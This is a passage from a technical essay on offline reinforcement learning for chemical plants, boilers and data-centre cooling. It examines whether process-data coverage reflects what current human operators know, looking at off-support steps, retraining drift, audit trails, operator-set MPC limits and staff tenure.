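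They also measured how often each controller went outside its training data. They scaled the variables to comparable units and averaged the distance from each step's state and action to the ten nearest training records. They counted a step as off-support if this average exceeded the 99th percentile of the same distance in logged runs held out of training. About 1% of the steps in those held-out runs are therefore off-support.

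| Controller | Failed start-ups | Highest temperature | Off-support steps in first 20 hours (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HOFLON without autoencoder penalty | 4 of 15 | 374.7 K | 45% |
| HOFLON as published | 0 of 15 | 363.6 K | 35% |
| HOFLON with penalty 10,000 times heavier | 0 of 15 | 356.8 K | 22% |
| Gaussian process, $\kappa = 0$ | 13 of 15 | 567.7 K | 80% |
| Gaussian process, $\kappa = 3$ | 0 of 15 | 355.7 K | 7.5% |
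| Logged PI controllers | 4 of 100 | 360.3 K | 0% |

In the failures at $\kappa = 0$, the optimizer exploited a gap in its data. After about ten hours, the controller raised the coolant temperature to its limit of 400 K, where the training data had no records. There the Gaussian process predicts the average return in its training data, which happened to be higher than its predictions for cooler settings. The reactor then ran away to more than 550 K.

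The published version of HOFLON succeeded even though its autoencoder penalty restrained it much less than the design suggests. At one logged state that Chan and colleagues examined, the penalty varied by only 0.024 across all permitted actions, while the critic's score varied by 247. The critic is a tree ensemble, which gives exactly the same score to whole blocks of actions, so the penalty mostly decides between actions with equal scores. Favouring those closer to the data was apparently enough to prevent the four failures.

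HOFLON completed all 15 start-ups even though a median of 35% of its first 40 steps were off-support, which is 14 steps, or seven of the first 20 hours. A controller can therefore perform well even when many of its steps fall outside prior coverage. The evidence is clearer still for the Gaussian-process controller. With $\kappa$ at 0.5, 1, 2 and 3, its median off-support share in the first 20 hours was 42%, 32%, 20% and 7.5% respectively, yet none of those 60 start-ups failed and the median returns differed by less than half a percent.

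Even if a crew had carried out all 100 logged start-ups by hand, HOFLON would have spent about seven of its first twenty hours combining states and actions in ways unlike anything the crew had done. The measure counts state and action together, so some of those steps may have involved a new action in a familiar state. The state matters more in a takeover, because the operator inherits it but can choose a different action. Taking over would also be risky near the onset of runaway, which *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* puts at roughly 365 K in a closely related simulation, depending on the concentrations in the tank. At least one of HOFLON's successful start-ups came within a couple of degrees of that temperature.

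Most of these controllers returned to well-recorded conditions after 20 hours, but some versions never did. When Chan and colleagues used a different kernel in the Gaussian process and set $\kappa$ to 1, a median of 100% of the steps after 20 hours were off-support. The coolant temperature typically changed by 4.3 K every half hour, as much as its entire range in the logs. Returns were still high because the reward did not penalize these changes. The two kernels had been almost equally accurate on held-out logged runs, so engineers could not have used that test to tell which one would keep the reactor in recorded conditions.

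With $\kappa$ at 3, this second kernel stayed on-support for 99.4% of the later steps. But it held the reactor 2 K above target with about a quarter less initiator than the PI controllers used in steady operation. Presumably the logged runs had passed through similar conditions on their way to the target. An operator might have brought the reactor through those conditions several times without ever having to hold it in them.

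### A critic that assumes past practice will resume

HOFLON's critic scores each action on the assumption that past behaviour takes over at the next step. In principle, this could help operators if operators had produced the logs, because the critic would then give higher scores to actions after which those operators had done well. That is close to preparing for an operator takeover, provided the present crew would act as those operators did.

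Chan and colleagues show what this assumption can support. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the true return from taking action $a$ and then resuming past practice, and suppose it always lies within $\kappa\sigma$ of the prediction. The controller chose the action $\pi(s)$ because its cautious score was at least as high as that of any past action $a$. It follows that

$$Q(s,\pi(s)) \ge Q(s,a) - 2\kappa\,\sigma(s,a) - \delta(s,a),$$

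where $\delta$ is the penalty for changing the previous setting. The new action can therefore be worse than the old one by at most $2\kappa\sigma + \delta$. Over a whole run, the possible loss is the average of this amount multiplied by $1/(1-\gamma)$, or ten times it here.

In this bound, $\sigma$ is the uncertainty about the *old* action in a state the *new* controller has reached. If the logs contain nothing like that state, $\sigma$ is large even for the most ordinary action, and the bound gives little assurance that returning to past practice would limit the loss. Chan and colleagues call the argument heuristic, partly because the PI controllers' moves depended on accumulated errors that the model's state leaves out. They also tested one starting condition and varied only the measurement noise, so the results don't show how the controller would respond to a disturbance.

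### Correcting actions with a convex cost model

*Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* takes a different approach, which leaves the learned policy alone and adjusts each action just before the plant receives it. A network predicts the cost $\hat c(s,a)$, the combined distance of polymer concentration and temperature from their targets. Its design makes the cost convex in the action, like a bowl, so moving downhill cannot end in a false minimum. The correction is

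$$a \leftarrow a - \eta\,\nabla_a \hat c(s,a),$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Nothing in this formula measures distance from the data. The corrected action stays near the original one only if engineers keep $\eta$ small.

Durkin, Stolte and colleagues tested the method on a start-up and two changes of product grade, scoring the worst logged run 0 and the best 100. They note that operators often intervene by hand during grade changes, which produces rich records, but their own logs again came from PI controllers with random gains. In the hardest case, a change to a higher polymer concentration, the logged runs averaged 41.4. A policy trained only to imitate these runs averaged 4.7 because it copied their sluggish control. The convex correction raised the policy's average to 66.9. Implicit Q-learning scored 88.4 without correction and 88.9 with it. On the start-up, correction slightly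 lowered implicit Q-learning's average, from 98.6 to 96.7, but raised its worst score from 72.7 to 81.1.

An ordinary network predicted the cost more accurately than a convex network, with an average error of 0.47 compared with 2.20, but corrections based on the convex network reduced the real cost more consistently. The two networks often recommended changing the coolant in opposite directions. The ordinary network may have learned to predict cost mainly from the state, which is easy when a controller always responds to a given state in much the same way. Such a model can have a small error on every record and still be wrong about the effect of changing the coolant. Prediction error, the usual test of a model-valid region, would not reveal this.

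The poor score for imitation also shows why a plant owner might not want an optimizer to stay close to past practice. If the logs mostly record mediocre operation, almost any worthwhile improvement means running the plant in a way it has rarely been run.

### DeepThermal: advice that operators carried out

Coal-fired power stations provided an early test on working equipment. *DeepThermal* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that four stations in China had adopted to burn coal more efficiently. It recommends settings for coal feeders, air valves and other equipment. Unlike the simulated reactor's logs, these plants' data came partly from people, because the stations ran semi-automatically and relied heavily on their operators' experience.

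The researchers trained the system on one to two years of records from more than 800 sensors. They left out much older data because equipment had changed or deteriorated since. After combining similar signals and resampling every 20 to 30 seconds, they had one to two million records, with 100 to 170 state variables and 30 to 50 actions. Leaving out older data helps the model match the current equipment, but many of the operators whose actions appear in even two years of records may since have left.

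DeepThermal first learns a simulator of the boiler and then trains a policy on a mixture of real and simulated steps. Two filters control which simulated steps the policy may learn from. One adds small random changes to the simulator's inputs and discards a step if the output changes too much. The other estimates how densely the historian covers the simulated state and action, using a score $p$ that approximates the logarithm of the density. Steps above a threshold $l$ keep their reward $r$. Below it, the reward becomes

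$$\hat r = \frac{r}{1 + c\,(l - p)}.$$

If $c$ is 5, for example, a score 0.2 below the threshold halves the reward. The threshold is a chosen percentile of the recorded data's scores. On a benchmark with a simulated running robot, a low percentile worked better for one dataset and a higher one for another, so the best threshold depended on how well the simulator had learned from each dataset.

Zhan, Xu and colleagues wanted the simulator to help the policy improve on what they call the "existing stereotyped control strategies of human operators". They used data density to decide how far to trust the simulator. In this design, a support constraint is a safeguard for a policy that is meant to depart from familiar practice.

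Operators applied the recommendations by hand. The screen showed the current and recommended value of each setting, and marked large differences in red and medium ones in yellow. Most tests lasted 1 to 1.5 hours, although one ran for just over two. At the Nanning station, combustion efficiency rose by up to 0.52, 0.31 and 0.48 percentage points at three loads. At Langfang, it rose by up to 0.65 points. The researchers estimate that a half-point gain at a 600-megawatt unit would save more than 4,000 tonnes of coal a year.

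These gains are measured from the value at the start of a test to the highest value during it, and a fluctuating signal will often exceed its starting value even if nothing has improved. Other measurements also improved, including the carbon left in the ash and the exhaust temperature, so the improvement was probably real. But a test of an hour or two cannot show whether it would last through changes in coal, weather and load, and the researchers ran no parallel period under ordinary control for comparison.

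The coloured differences between current and recommended settings effectively gave a running measure of how far the system's advice departed from the crew's own choices. Zhan, Xu and colleagues report the efficiency gains but not the size of those differences or how often operators declined to follow the advice.

### Closed-loop control of data centres and a distillation tower

Researchers have run longer trials in data-centre cooling, with software making the changes itself. In *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) put a learned policy in direct control of the air-cooling units in a large production data centre. Over 2,000 hours of experiments, the policy used 14 to 21% less cooling energy without breaking a safety or operating limit. Cooling takes about 30 to 40% of a typical centre's energy, so the saving would be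 roughly 4 to 8% of the total.

One team had limited historical data and compensated by building physics into its model. The model represents the physical dependencies inside the server room as a graph and respects time-reversal symmetry, a regularity of the underlying physical laws. If this works as intended, the model can be accurate in conditions that the historian covers thinly. Meta went further. *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) describes how its engineers supplemented sensor records with simulations of "potential, but not yet experienced conditions". A policy trained this way may competently handle a heatwave that neither the plant nor its staff have experienced before.

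The best-known result in this field is Google's 2016 report that a neural network's recommendations had cut cooling energy by 40%. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) traces much of the recent research to this report and notes later criticism that the claim lacked peer review and that others could not reproduce it.

The longest record of closed-loop control comes from a chemical plant. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* (2026) reports a presentation by the rubber producer ENEOS Materials. The automation company Yokogawa supplied the control software and sponsored the coverage. The policy learned on a simulator built from plant data, so this was not strictly offline reinforcement learning, but the article gives an unusually clear history of the operators' role.

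At one butadiene purification tower in Yokkaichi, Japan, operators used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady and recover waste heat. During a six-month trial, they reviewed the software's recommendations and entered the ones they accepted. The software then took over the valves, and in early 2022 it ran the tower for 35 days without a manual takeover or any product outside specification. PROCESS Worldwide reported in *Yokogawa's Autonomous Control AI to Be Officially Used for Chemical Plant* that ENEOS formally adopted the system after a year of testing. By 2026 the system had run for more than four years. ENEOS says it uses about 40% less steam than manual control.

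Over those years, outdoor temperature swung by about 40°C and feed composition changed daily, which is a much more demanding test than an hour at a steady load. Operators also lost a great deal of practice, since at the old pace of one adjustment every 15 minutes they would have made about 140,000 adjustments in four years. An operator who joined after the changeover may have seen the tower in every season without ever keeping its level steady by hand.

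Operators' loss of practice may not matter much at Yokkaichi. Only two valves are involved, and the 15 minutes between adjustments give operators time to think. The plant still has its ordinary controllers, alarms and automatic shutdowns, and operators can switch the software off. The same loss of practice would be more worrying in a reactor that can run away within minutes.

### Retraining on the optimizer's own operation

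A learned model needs new data as equipment ages. DeepThermal is designed to be retrained every few months on recent records, and Chan and colleagues suggest retraining their critic as more transitions become available. If the optimizer has been in control, many of the new records show its own decisions.

Suppose, for example, that engineers log 100 of HOFLON's start-ups, use most of them as the new training data, and set the off-support threshold with the remaining few. By the definition above, only about 1% of the steps in those held-out runs would then be off-support, whereas the median share among early steps had been 35%. The start-ups would be the same as before, and no operator would have practised in the meantime.

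This extra coverage is legitimate evidence about the model's validity, because the reactor did pass through those states and engineers can now compare the model's predictions with what happened. But an optimizer that always makes the same move in a given state produces many records but little information about the alternatives.

Older human data also drop out. If engineers train on the most recent $W$ months, then $t$ months after an optimizer takes closed-loop control, the share of the data from before the changeover is

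$$\max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{t}{W}\right).$$

With an 18-month window, half of those earlier records are gone after nine months and all of them after eighteen. A longer window would keep them longer, but the model would also learn from data on equipment that has since changed.

Retraining weakens even a constraint that keeps the policy close to recorded behaviour. Suppose the first policy $\pi_1$ stays within a total variation distance of 0.1 of human practice $\mu_H$, and each later policy stays within 0.1 of the one before it because the training data now come entirely from that policy. Adding up the steps gives

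$$\mathrm{TV}(\pi_n, \mu_H) \le 0.1\,n.$$

After ten rounds the bound reaches 1, which allows the policy to share no actions with what operators used to do. Real policies might change far less, especially once they are close to the best available operation. But a policy can satisfy the constraint in every round and still move steadily away from anything a person has done.

Keeping people in the loop slows this down but makes the records harder to interpret. When an operator types in a recommended valve position, the historian may store it as a manual action. The operator has made the move and can watch the plant respond, but the software chose the setting. Several months of this would fill the historian with apparent human decisions that follow the optimizer's policy. To distinguish these from operators' own decisions, the plant would have to store each recommendation alongside the operator's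 choice. Even then, matching values wouldn't prove that the operator had relied on the advice, because an experienced person might have picked the same setting anyway.

When the software only recommends moves, operators still use the controls regularly and can refuse a move. Experiments on training would have to measure how much they learn by carrying out the software's recommendations. Under closed-loop control, operators use the controls only when the software is off, for instance during maintenance or after a fault.

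### What the trials left unmeasured

None of these studies reports how well operators could run the plant from the states its optimizer had chosen. The simulations had no operators. The DeepThermal trials measured combustion, and the data-centre trials measured energy use and breaches of operating limits. At ENEOS, a manager said that the long review period helped operators understand and trust the software, but Control Global reports no measurement of either. Operators who trust a controller may also be unable to run the plant without it.

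The researchers may have been able to collect useful data during a DeepThermal test, for example by hiding the recommendations at the start and end and asking the operator to hold the new settings for half an hour each time. ENEOS could report how often crews have gone back to conventional control since 2022, for how long, and how steady the tower's level was during those periods.

Durkin and colleagues propose a trial that comes closer than any of these. Before HOFLON controls a real plant, they would run it in shadow mode, logging its proposed moves while the existing control system runs the plant. They would track how much its proposals differ from the actual moves, how well its predictions match the rewards obtained, and how near the plant comes to its safety limits. If the present crew were running the plant by hand, the difference in moves would compare the software with current human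 practice. But the plant would reach only the states the crew took it to, so the trial couldn't show how the crew or HOFLON would respond to states that only HOFLON would have reached.

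## Who was controlling the plant when the data were recorded

The shadow trial that Durkin and colleagues propose would compare software with human practice only if people were choosing the moves during the trial. Stored records raise the same difficulty, because someone has to work out afterwards which moves people made. The mode of each loop is the natural place to start, since a person sets the valve in manual and the controller sets it in automatic.

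### How many loops run in manual

Desborough and Miller graded 26,000 PID controllers from a range of continuous process industries in a 2002 Honeywell survey, reported in *Increasing Customer Value of Industrial Control Performance Monitoring*. (A PID controller is a PI controller that also responds to how fast the error is changing.) They classed 36% as "open loop", meaning the controller was in manual or its output was stuck at a limit for more than 30% of the sampled data.

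The 36% is a share of controllers, not of time. If each of those controllers was open loop for just over 30% of the time and the others never were, the open-loop share of all controller-hours would be about 11%. If they were always open loop and the others were open loop for just under 30% of the time, it would be about 55%. The survey is compatible with anything in between, and some of the open-loop hours belong to controllers in automatic whose valves were fully open or shut. Elsewhere in the paper, Desborough and Miller write that almost 30% of the controllers were open loop because an operator had intervened to remove automatic control. That doesn't fit their definition, which also counts controllers with stuck outputs.

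More recent figures come from Nash (2020), the president of Control Station, which sells software for monitoring control loops. Using data from 116 of its customers' plants, the company found that 14% of controllers spent most of their time outside their designated "normal" mode and another 5% were occasionally outside it. In a 1993 article, David Ender, who ran the company Techmation, put the share at over 30%. Nash concludes from this comparison that plants now use automatic control much more.

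They probably do, but the size of the change is uncertain. Nash himself calls Ender's findings anecdotal, and plants that buy monitoring software may look after their loops better than most. A loop's normal mode also isn't always automatic. A loop designed for cascade counts as outside its normal mode when it runs in automatic, although a controller is still moving the valve, while a bypass valve whose normal mode is manual counts as normal even if an operator adjusts it every hour.

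Staff at some plants may not know which modes their loops are in. *Loop Controllers*, an article in Control Engineering, reports a 2005 survey of people who used stand-alone loop controllers. Asked how often they checked whether these loops were running open or closed, 24% said daily and 41% did not know.

### Manual mode without anyone steering

A controller can stay in manual for years without anyone touching it. Desborough and Miller give the example of a bypass flow controller that the plant uses only during start-up. Many other controllers they found in manual were obsolete, or had a problem that prevented operators from switching them to automatic. The valve on such a controller may stay 35% open from one shutdown to the next. The historian will then hold thousands of hours in manual during which the crew got no practice in using the valve to control anything.

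They also describe a loop in manual that kept an operator busy. In their scenario, a night-shift operator retunes a controller for maximum production, and the day shift, which is trying to save energy, doesn't know about the change. After several alarms, the day operator puts the controller in manual and has to keep adjusting it for the rest of the shift. The mode tag, the historian's record of the loop's mode, has the same value here as it does for the forgotten bypass valve, but the output differs because the day operator keeps changing it.

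Operators also control the plant while loops are in automatic, by changing setpoints. An operator who raises a reactor's temperature setpoint in six steps over an afternoon, watching the pressure after each, is learning how the reactor responds to temperature, though not how to hold the temperature by hand with the coolant valve. That afternoon would count as fully automatic in a survey of controller modes.

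The hours that operators spend in manual are unlikely to be a random sample of the plant's states. Nash reports that operators tend to take over critical or dangerous loops when these run at or near a constraint, and that they often do the same when the production rate changes greatly. Operators have told him that they feel safer when in control. If this is common, crews may have more hands-on experience near the plant's limits than one would infer from the total hours in manual. Optimizers also tend to push the plant towards those limits. But an operator who takes over near a limit may well move the plant away from it, and would then have practised retreating from the limit rather than holding the plant there.

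### What identifies a person's action

To attribute a recorded move to a person, an analyst has to combine several kinds of record, which plants often keep in different places.

| Record | What it can show | What it leaves open | Where plants usually keep it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mode tag | Whether the loop was in manual, automatic or cascade | Whether anyone was attending to it | Historian, if engineers chose to store it |
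| Setpoint and output values | When a target or a valve signal changed, and by how much | Who or what changed it | Historian |
| Alarm and event journal | Alarms, mode changes and tuning changes | What the operator was trying to do | Control system, sometimes copied to the historian |
| Operator audit trail | Each entry made through the control system | Which person made it, if a crew shares a login | Control system's event log or the historian |
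| Shift log | Reasons, in the operators' own words | Exact times and sizes of moves | Separate text files or books |
| Shift roster | Who was on duty | Which of them acted | Personnel or scheduling system |

Setpoint changes are particularly ambiguous evidence of who was controlling the plant. Control Station's *Turning Historian Data Into Plant-Wide PID Tuning* (2026) lists three sources for them: an operator changing the production rate, a primary controller in a cascade, and an advanced control layer that adjusts its targets every three minutes. Such a layer makes 480 changes a day to each setpoint, so if operators also changed one of those setpoints 20 times a day, they would account for 4% of its recorded changes. Control Station's software can fit a model to a change from any source, which is sensible for tuning a controller, but the same record is a poor measure of how often operators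 tried something and watched the result.

Suppose a steam valve moves from 40% to 45% at 02:10. If its mode tag reads automatic, the control loop moved it, though perhaps because an operator had just raised the setpoint. If the tag reads cascade, the analyst has to find which controller supplied the setpoint and who or what set that controller's target. If it reads manual, a person probably moved the valve, but a program can also write to an output in manual. In most of these cases, a matching entry in the audit trail identifies the source of the change. The roster then narrows down who acted to two or three people.

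Some human actions never reach the control system. Desborough and Miller mention that control-room operators also run the plant by instructing outside operators, who work among the equipment. When an outside operator turns a handwheel, the historian may store only the change in flow that follows.

### Mining the audit trail

Desborough and Miller write that operators make hundreds of interventions in a shift, including changes to setpoints, modes, valve outputs, and the limits and cost inputs of predictive controllers. They add that the control system's event log holds most of these interventions. At 300 per 12-hour shift, the operators in a control room would make about 219,000 a year. The power plant whose historian ABB studied generates about that many events of all kinds in a day, so human actions could easily be well under 1% of what such a plant stores.

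Schmidt and colleagues worked with six months of that plant's data. Their method lists the interventions, then groups those close together in time into cases, each meant to contain one piece of an operator's work. To find what prompted a case, it compares moving averages of certain signals just before the case with their long-term values and treats large differences as candidate causes. It then clusters cases in which operators seem to have followed similar strategies, and a separate tool turns each cluster into a workflow. An expert checks the workflow before operators see it. One example workflow covers how to handle a burner in a waste incinerator.

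The count of how often a crew has dealt with a situation depends a good deal on how actions are grouped in time. Suppose an operator acts at 0, 4, 9, 31 and 36 minutes. These actions count as two cases if a gap of more than 10 minutes starts a new case, but as one if gaps of up to 30 minutes are allowed. Schmidt and colleagues let the user adjust this gap with a slider and describe how to choose its length as work in progress. A slow process needs a longer gap than a fast one, because an operator may wait 25 minutes for the temperature to respond to one move before making the next.

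Two other choices limit what the mined workflows can show about operators' skill. For this plant, the search for causes used only signals that were part of the case. If an operator responded to the flame or to a pressure elsewhere, the method could not find that cue. Users can also filter out steps that operators rarely took. This leaves a clear guide for the usual situation, but it may remove what an experienced operator does when the usual steps fail.

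Audit trails can still reveal more about operator practice than process measurements can. Tan, Schmidt and colleagues, who tested ABB's Augmented Operator on data from the Draugen oil platform off Norway, point out that the trails also yield reaction times and the waits between actions. Short, steady waits might suggest that the crew knows the routine well, or equally that someone was reading steps from a sheet.

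Repeated intervention doesn't guarantee understanding, either. Draugen's data included occasions when an operator restarted a pump several times after it had tripped. Service reports from earlier years, which ABB's tool made searchable, helped operators establish that low suction pressure was causing the trips. A simple count of restarts would have shown that operators had a lot of practice restarting the pump, even though they didn't yet know why it kept tripping.

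Control Station describes a similar case at a Canadian oil sands site, where a vessel called a test separator received the output of a different well pair roughly each day. It ran smoothly with some pairs and badly with others. The operations team had struggled with the variation but could not see the pattern, because the standard trend display did not show which pair was feeding the vessel. Control Station's software revealed the pattern by sorting models fitted to historian data by well pair. In this account, which is a vendor's description of its own product, the historian covered both conditions thoroughly, and the crew had worked in both many times without recognizing them as separate conditions.

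### Short interventions and slow sampling

A historian that stores a value every few minutes can miss an intervention. Control Station says that sampling intervals used to be five minutes or longer and have come down to one second on modern platforms. The long intervals were partly due to older control systems, which Desborough and Miller report could typically pass fewer than 1,000 measurements a second to an outside computer. A plant with 2,000 loops, each with a measurement, setpoint, output and mode, has 8,000 values to transfer, so transferring them all once would take at least eight seconds.

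Suppose a coolant valve is in automatic at 40% when the historian takes a sample at 10:00. At 10:01:10 an operator switches the loop to manual and opens the valve to 46%. The reactor temperature starts to fall, so the operator closes the valve to 42% at 10:02:40 and returns the loop to automatic at 10:03:30. The next sample, at 10:05, shows the loop in automatic with the valve at 41%. The historian has recorded the fall in temperature but not the action that caused it. A model trained on these samples may attribute the fall to something else. A count of hours in manual will also miss these 140 seconds, in which the operator learned how quickly this reactor cools.

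If the sampling times are unrelated to the operator's actions, the chance that at least one sample falls within an intervention of length $d$ is

$$P = \min\left(1, \frac{d}{T}\right),$$

where $T$ is the sampling interval. For 140 seconds and five-minute samples, this is 47%. A single sample would show that the loop had been in manual but not that the operator had moved the valve twice. With one-second samples, the whole sequence is visible.

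Compression can drop small moves but keeps large ones, even brief ones, because the archive's interpolation only has to be right to within a set tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.5% of the valve's range, an operator could hold a difficult reactor steady for an hour with alternating adjustments of 0.3%, and the archive might keep only the first and last values. The stored output would then be the same as if the operator had left the valve alone. Skilled control often consists of small, early corrections, so this loss could make the best operators seem inactive.

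An audit trail avoids both problems if it stores every entry when the operator makes it. In the coolant example it would contain four entries, two for changes of mode and two for changes of output. Older trails may no longer exist, though, or may be in a control system that the plant has since replaced. The oldest part of a historian is therefore likely to have the slowest sampling and the weakest evidence about who acted, although Nash's comparison suggests that operators ran more loops by hand at that time.

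### What cleaning removes

Model builders often have good reason to train on steady production alone, because a model of full-load operation can become less accurate if its training data include hours when the plant was empty or half filled. In *Beware of the state*, Tan, Hollender and colleagues describe ABB software that sorts unlabelled historian data into running, not running, start-up and shutdown, and then looks for further states within these. In one example, they removed the periods when the plant was not running before looking for differences in fuel mix. They also suggest training a separate model for each important operating state on data from that state alone, because it captures the state better than a general model.

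In another of their examples, the plant ran about 65% of the time and was down about 20%, which leaves about 15% for start-ups and shutdowns. People are likely to do the most by hand during those hours. Desborough and Miller note that plants don't usually use MPC in start-up or shutdown, because it often works only over a limited range of production rates.

To see what keeping only data from steady production could do, suppose that operators in a plant with those proportions control an important loop by hand for 60% of start-up and shutdown hours and 5% of running hours.

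| | Hours in a year | Hours with hands-on control |
|---|---|---|
| Running | 5,694 | 285 |
| Start-up and shutdown | 1,314 | 788 |
| Not running | 1,752 | 0 |
| Total | 8,760 | 1,073 |

Keeping only the running hours removes 73% of the manual hours. If the model builder also deletes manual periods as untypical, the remaining 285 manual hours are lost. Coverage computed from the cleaned data would then describe only states in which the plant was under automatic control. The 60% and 5% are invented, but keeping only running hours removes a disproportionate share of manual work in any plant where people do more by hand during transients than during steady production.

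The same rule would delete failed starts. The example of operating states in *Beware of the state* includes one transition from start-up straight back to not running, which Tan, Hollender and colleagues suggest may have been a failed start. One failed start is an outlier for a model of normal production, but the crew that went through it may have learned more from it than from months of steady running.

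Records deleted from a training set remain in the historian. An analyst could use software that recognises start-ups and shutdowns, or a list of the intervals a model builder discarded, to find the hours in which operators probably did the most. Coverage calculated from the cleaned set could mislead readers if someone presents it as a record of how people have run the plant.

### The limits operators give to predictive controllers

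Operators also leave evidence of what they are comfortable with in the limits they set for MPC. A predictive controller chooses each of its moves subject to limits of the form

$$u_{\min} \le u \le u_{\max}, \qquad |\Delta u| \le \delta,$$

where $u$ might be a feed rate or a reactor temperature setpoint, and $\Delta u$ is its change in one step. Engineers usually set an outer range, and operators can narrow it from the control room. If an operator brings $u_{\min}$ and $u_{\max}$ almost together, or makes $\delta$ very small, the MPC remains switched on but can do very little.

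Desborough and Miller estimate that as many as 30% of predictive controllers were inoperative, and that operators had made a similar number ineffective by clamping their limits. In the experience of many users they cite, these controllers' performance depended more on how operators set the limits than on how much the variables fluctuated. The estimate is rough and more than 20 years old, so it doesn't show how common the practice is today, but it does show that the practice was common enough then for plants to treat it as a serious problem.

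These limits have an advantage over visited states as evidence of comfort, because each limit is someone's decision about how far the software may go. A plant can drift into a state that nobody wanted, or software can take it there while the crew watches. If the engineers permit a feed rate of up to 120 tonnes an hour and operators keep setting the limit at 104, the operators probably have a reason for not going higher.

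Discomfort with running the plant there by hand is only one possible reason for narrowing the range. A valve may have been sticking, a tank downstream may have been full, or a manager may have told the operators to do it. They may also have narrowed the range for a single afternoon and forgotten to widen it again. At BP's Grangemouth refinery in Scotland, Desborough and Miller describe an MPC that was often fully constrained in 1998 because the temperatures in a reactor had started to oscillate. A consultant and a review of the controls identified four poorly tuned PID controllers among the causes. After retuning, updates to a few of the MPC's models and changes to the temperature constraints, the unit could process more feed. It would have been wrong to treat the earlier constraints as a record of what the crew knew.

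Wide limits are even weaker evidence of familiarity. An operator may leave the ceiling at 120 tonnes an hour because the MPC has always handled it well, and would then have no more practice at 120 than can be inferred from the software's record. Each limit also applies to only one variable, so the limits cannot show that an operator is comfortable with high feed or high temperature but not with both together. They are therefore better evidence of which conditions operators prefer to avoid than of which conditions they could take over in.

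Comparing crews would remove some of the ambiguity. If the day shift regularly sets the ceiling at 110 and the night shift sets it at 104, with the same feed, product and equipment, a sticking valve or a full tank is a less likely explanation for the lower ceiling. A difference in experience is a more likely one, although the night shift may also have fewer people to call on if something goes wrong.

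Operator-set limits also make coverage some evidence of operator familiarity. If operators have confined an MPC to a narrow range for years, the historian's coverage of that range partly reflects their judgement, even though software made every move. The optimizer's support constraint would then preserve some of their caution. But the judgement is that of whoever set the limits at the time, and letting software run the plant at a given feed rate takes much less skill than holding it there manually.

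### How much of the record falls within the present crew's time

A historian can easily hold ten years of data, and many of the people who worked in the control room at the start of that period may have left. Half of all US workers had been with their current employer for 4.1 years or less in January 2026, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Median tenure with current employer was 4.1 years in January 2026*. Tenure at chemical plants, refineries and power stations may differ a good deal from that national figure.

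In a plant that matches the national median, half of the present employees had not yet joined when the historian stored the first 5.9 years of a ten-year record. To estimate how much of the whole record falls within the present staff's time, suppose that people leave at a constant rate and the plant replaces them as they go. The share of present staff who were already employed $a$ years ago is then $2^{-a/m}$, where $m$ is the median tenure. Averaged over a record of $T$ years, this gives

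$$\frac{m}{T \ln 2}\left(1 - 2^{-T/m}\right).$$

| Plant | Median tenure | Part of a ten-year record from before the median employee joined | Average share of present staff employed when the data were stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the median for all US workers | 4.1 years | 59% | 48% |
| Hypothetical plant with longer-serving staff | 8 years | 20% | 67% |
| Hypothetical plant with very long-serving staff | 12 years | None | 76% |

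When four crews cover the week in turn, each operator is on duty for about a quarter of the hours. If the plant's median job tenure matched the national median, its average current employee, assuming they had always been an operator, would have been on duty for about 12% of the ten-year record. If the plant's median were eight years, the figure would be 17%. They would have controlled any particular loop manually for only part of that time.

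The tenure formula probably underestimates the number of veterans. With a median of 4.1 years, it predicts that about 18% of workers have been with their employer for ten years or more. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports 30% for workers aged 25 and over, though that figure excludes the youngest workers. Real workforces seem to contain a long-serving group and others who leave sooner. A few veterans may therefore hold much of a crew's experience of older conditions, and losing one of them matters more than you would expect from the average tenure.

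Tenure is also an imperfect measure of time at the controls. The bureau's figures come from a survey of about 60,000 households, cover every kind of worker, and count years with the employer rather than years in one job. An operator who moved last month from the boiler house to the reactor may have 15 years of tenure and almost no experience of the reactor, while a new hire from a competitor may have spent 15 years on a very similar one. A plant would learn more from its own personnel records.

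A fall in staff tenure would not show up in coverage. Suppose median tenure at a power station dropped from nine years to five over a decade. By the formula above, the average share of current staff who had been employed during a ten-year record would fall from 70% to 54%. But the station's historian could have as much data around each state at the end of the decade as at the start.

Training on recent data avoids part of this problem. At a plant with the national median job tenure, most current staff would have been employed throughout the one or two years of records that DeepThermal used, but many would not. EconoTimes' *Median U.S. Job Tenure Rebounds to 4.1 Years in January 2026* (2026) reports from the same official survey that 20.6% of all US workers had been with their employer for a year or less.

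### Old equipment and departed operators

Old data become less useful to a model when the plant changes. According to Control Station, valve wear and fouling gradually alter a loop's response, so the same change in valve signal has a larger or smaller effect than it did a few months before. Other changes are sudden and later reversed. Desborough and Miller describe a plant where an environmental team tightened the packing around valve stems to stop gas leaks. This made the valves stick, and weeks later, after operators complained about sluggish control, the control engineer had a technician loosen the packing again. Records from before the tightening would match the behavior of the loosened valves better than records from the weeks in between, even though they are older.

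Replacing a valve makes the data recorded before the replacement less reliable for modelling that valve. When an operator leaves, the plant instead loses the experience from that person's shifts, which are scattered through the whole record up to the last day.

Suppose four operators have shared the shifts equally for ten years. The plant replaced an important valve three years ago, and one of the four retired last month. An engineer who wants an accurate model keeps only the last three years of data. The retired operator ran the plant for a quarter of that time, and the data from those hours are good evidence about the valve but no evidence about what the present crew has done. The three remaining operators ran the plant for three quarters of the seven years that the engineer discards. Data from those years are poor evidence about the new valve, but much of what the operators learned then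 about the rest of the process may still be useful, depending on how much they have forgotten and how far the new valve has changed the way the plant responds.

A single cut-off date therefore cannot select the right records for judging both model validity and operator familiarity. Gradually giving older records less weight does not work either, because the newest records include shifts run by an operator who has since retired. Weighting the data by the present crew's experience would require matching the timestamps to a shift roster, and plants that keep rosters mainly for payroll may not have kept them for as long as the process data.

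## Laboratory experiments on how people learn to control a process

A roster can show who was on duty while the plant was in a given state, and an audit trail can show which moves they made. Whether those operators could run the plant in that state again depends on what they learned there. People may learn less from watching a process than from running it, and their skill may not extend far beyond the states they practised in and may fade without use. Psychologists have run experiments on these questions since the 1960s, mostly with students and small processes on a table or a screen.

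### Does watching a controller teach control?

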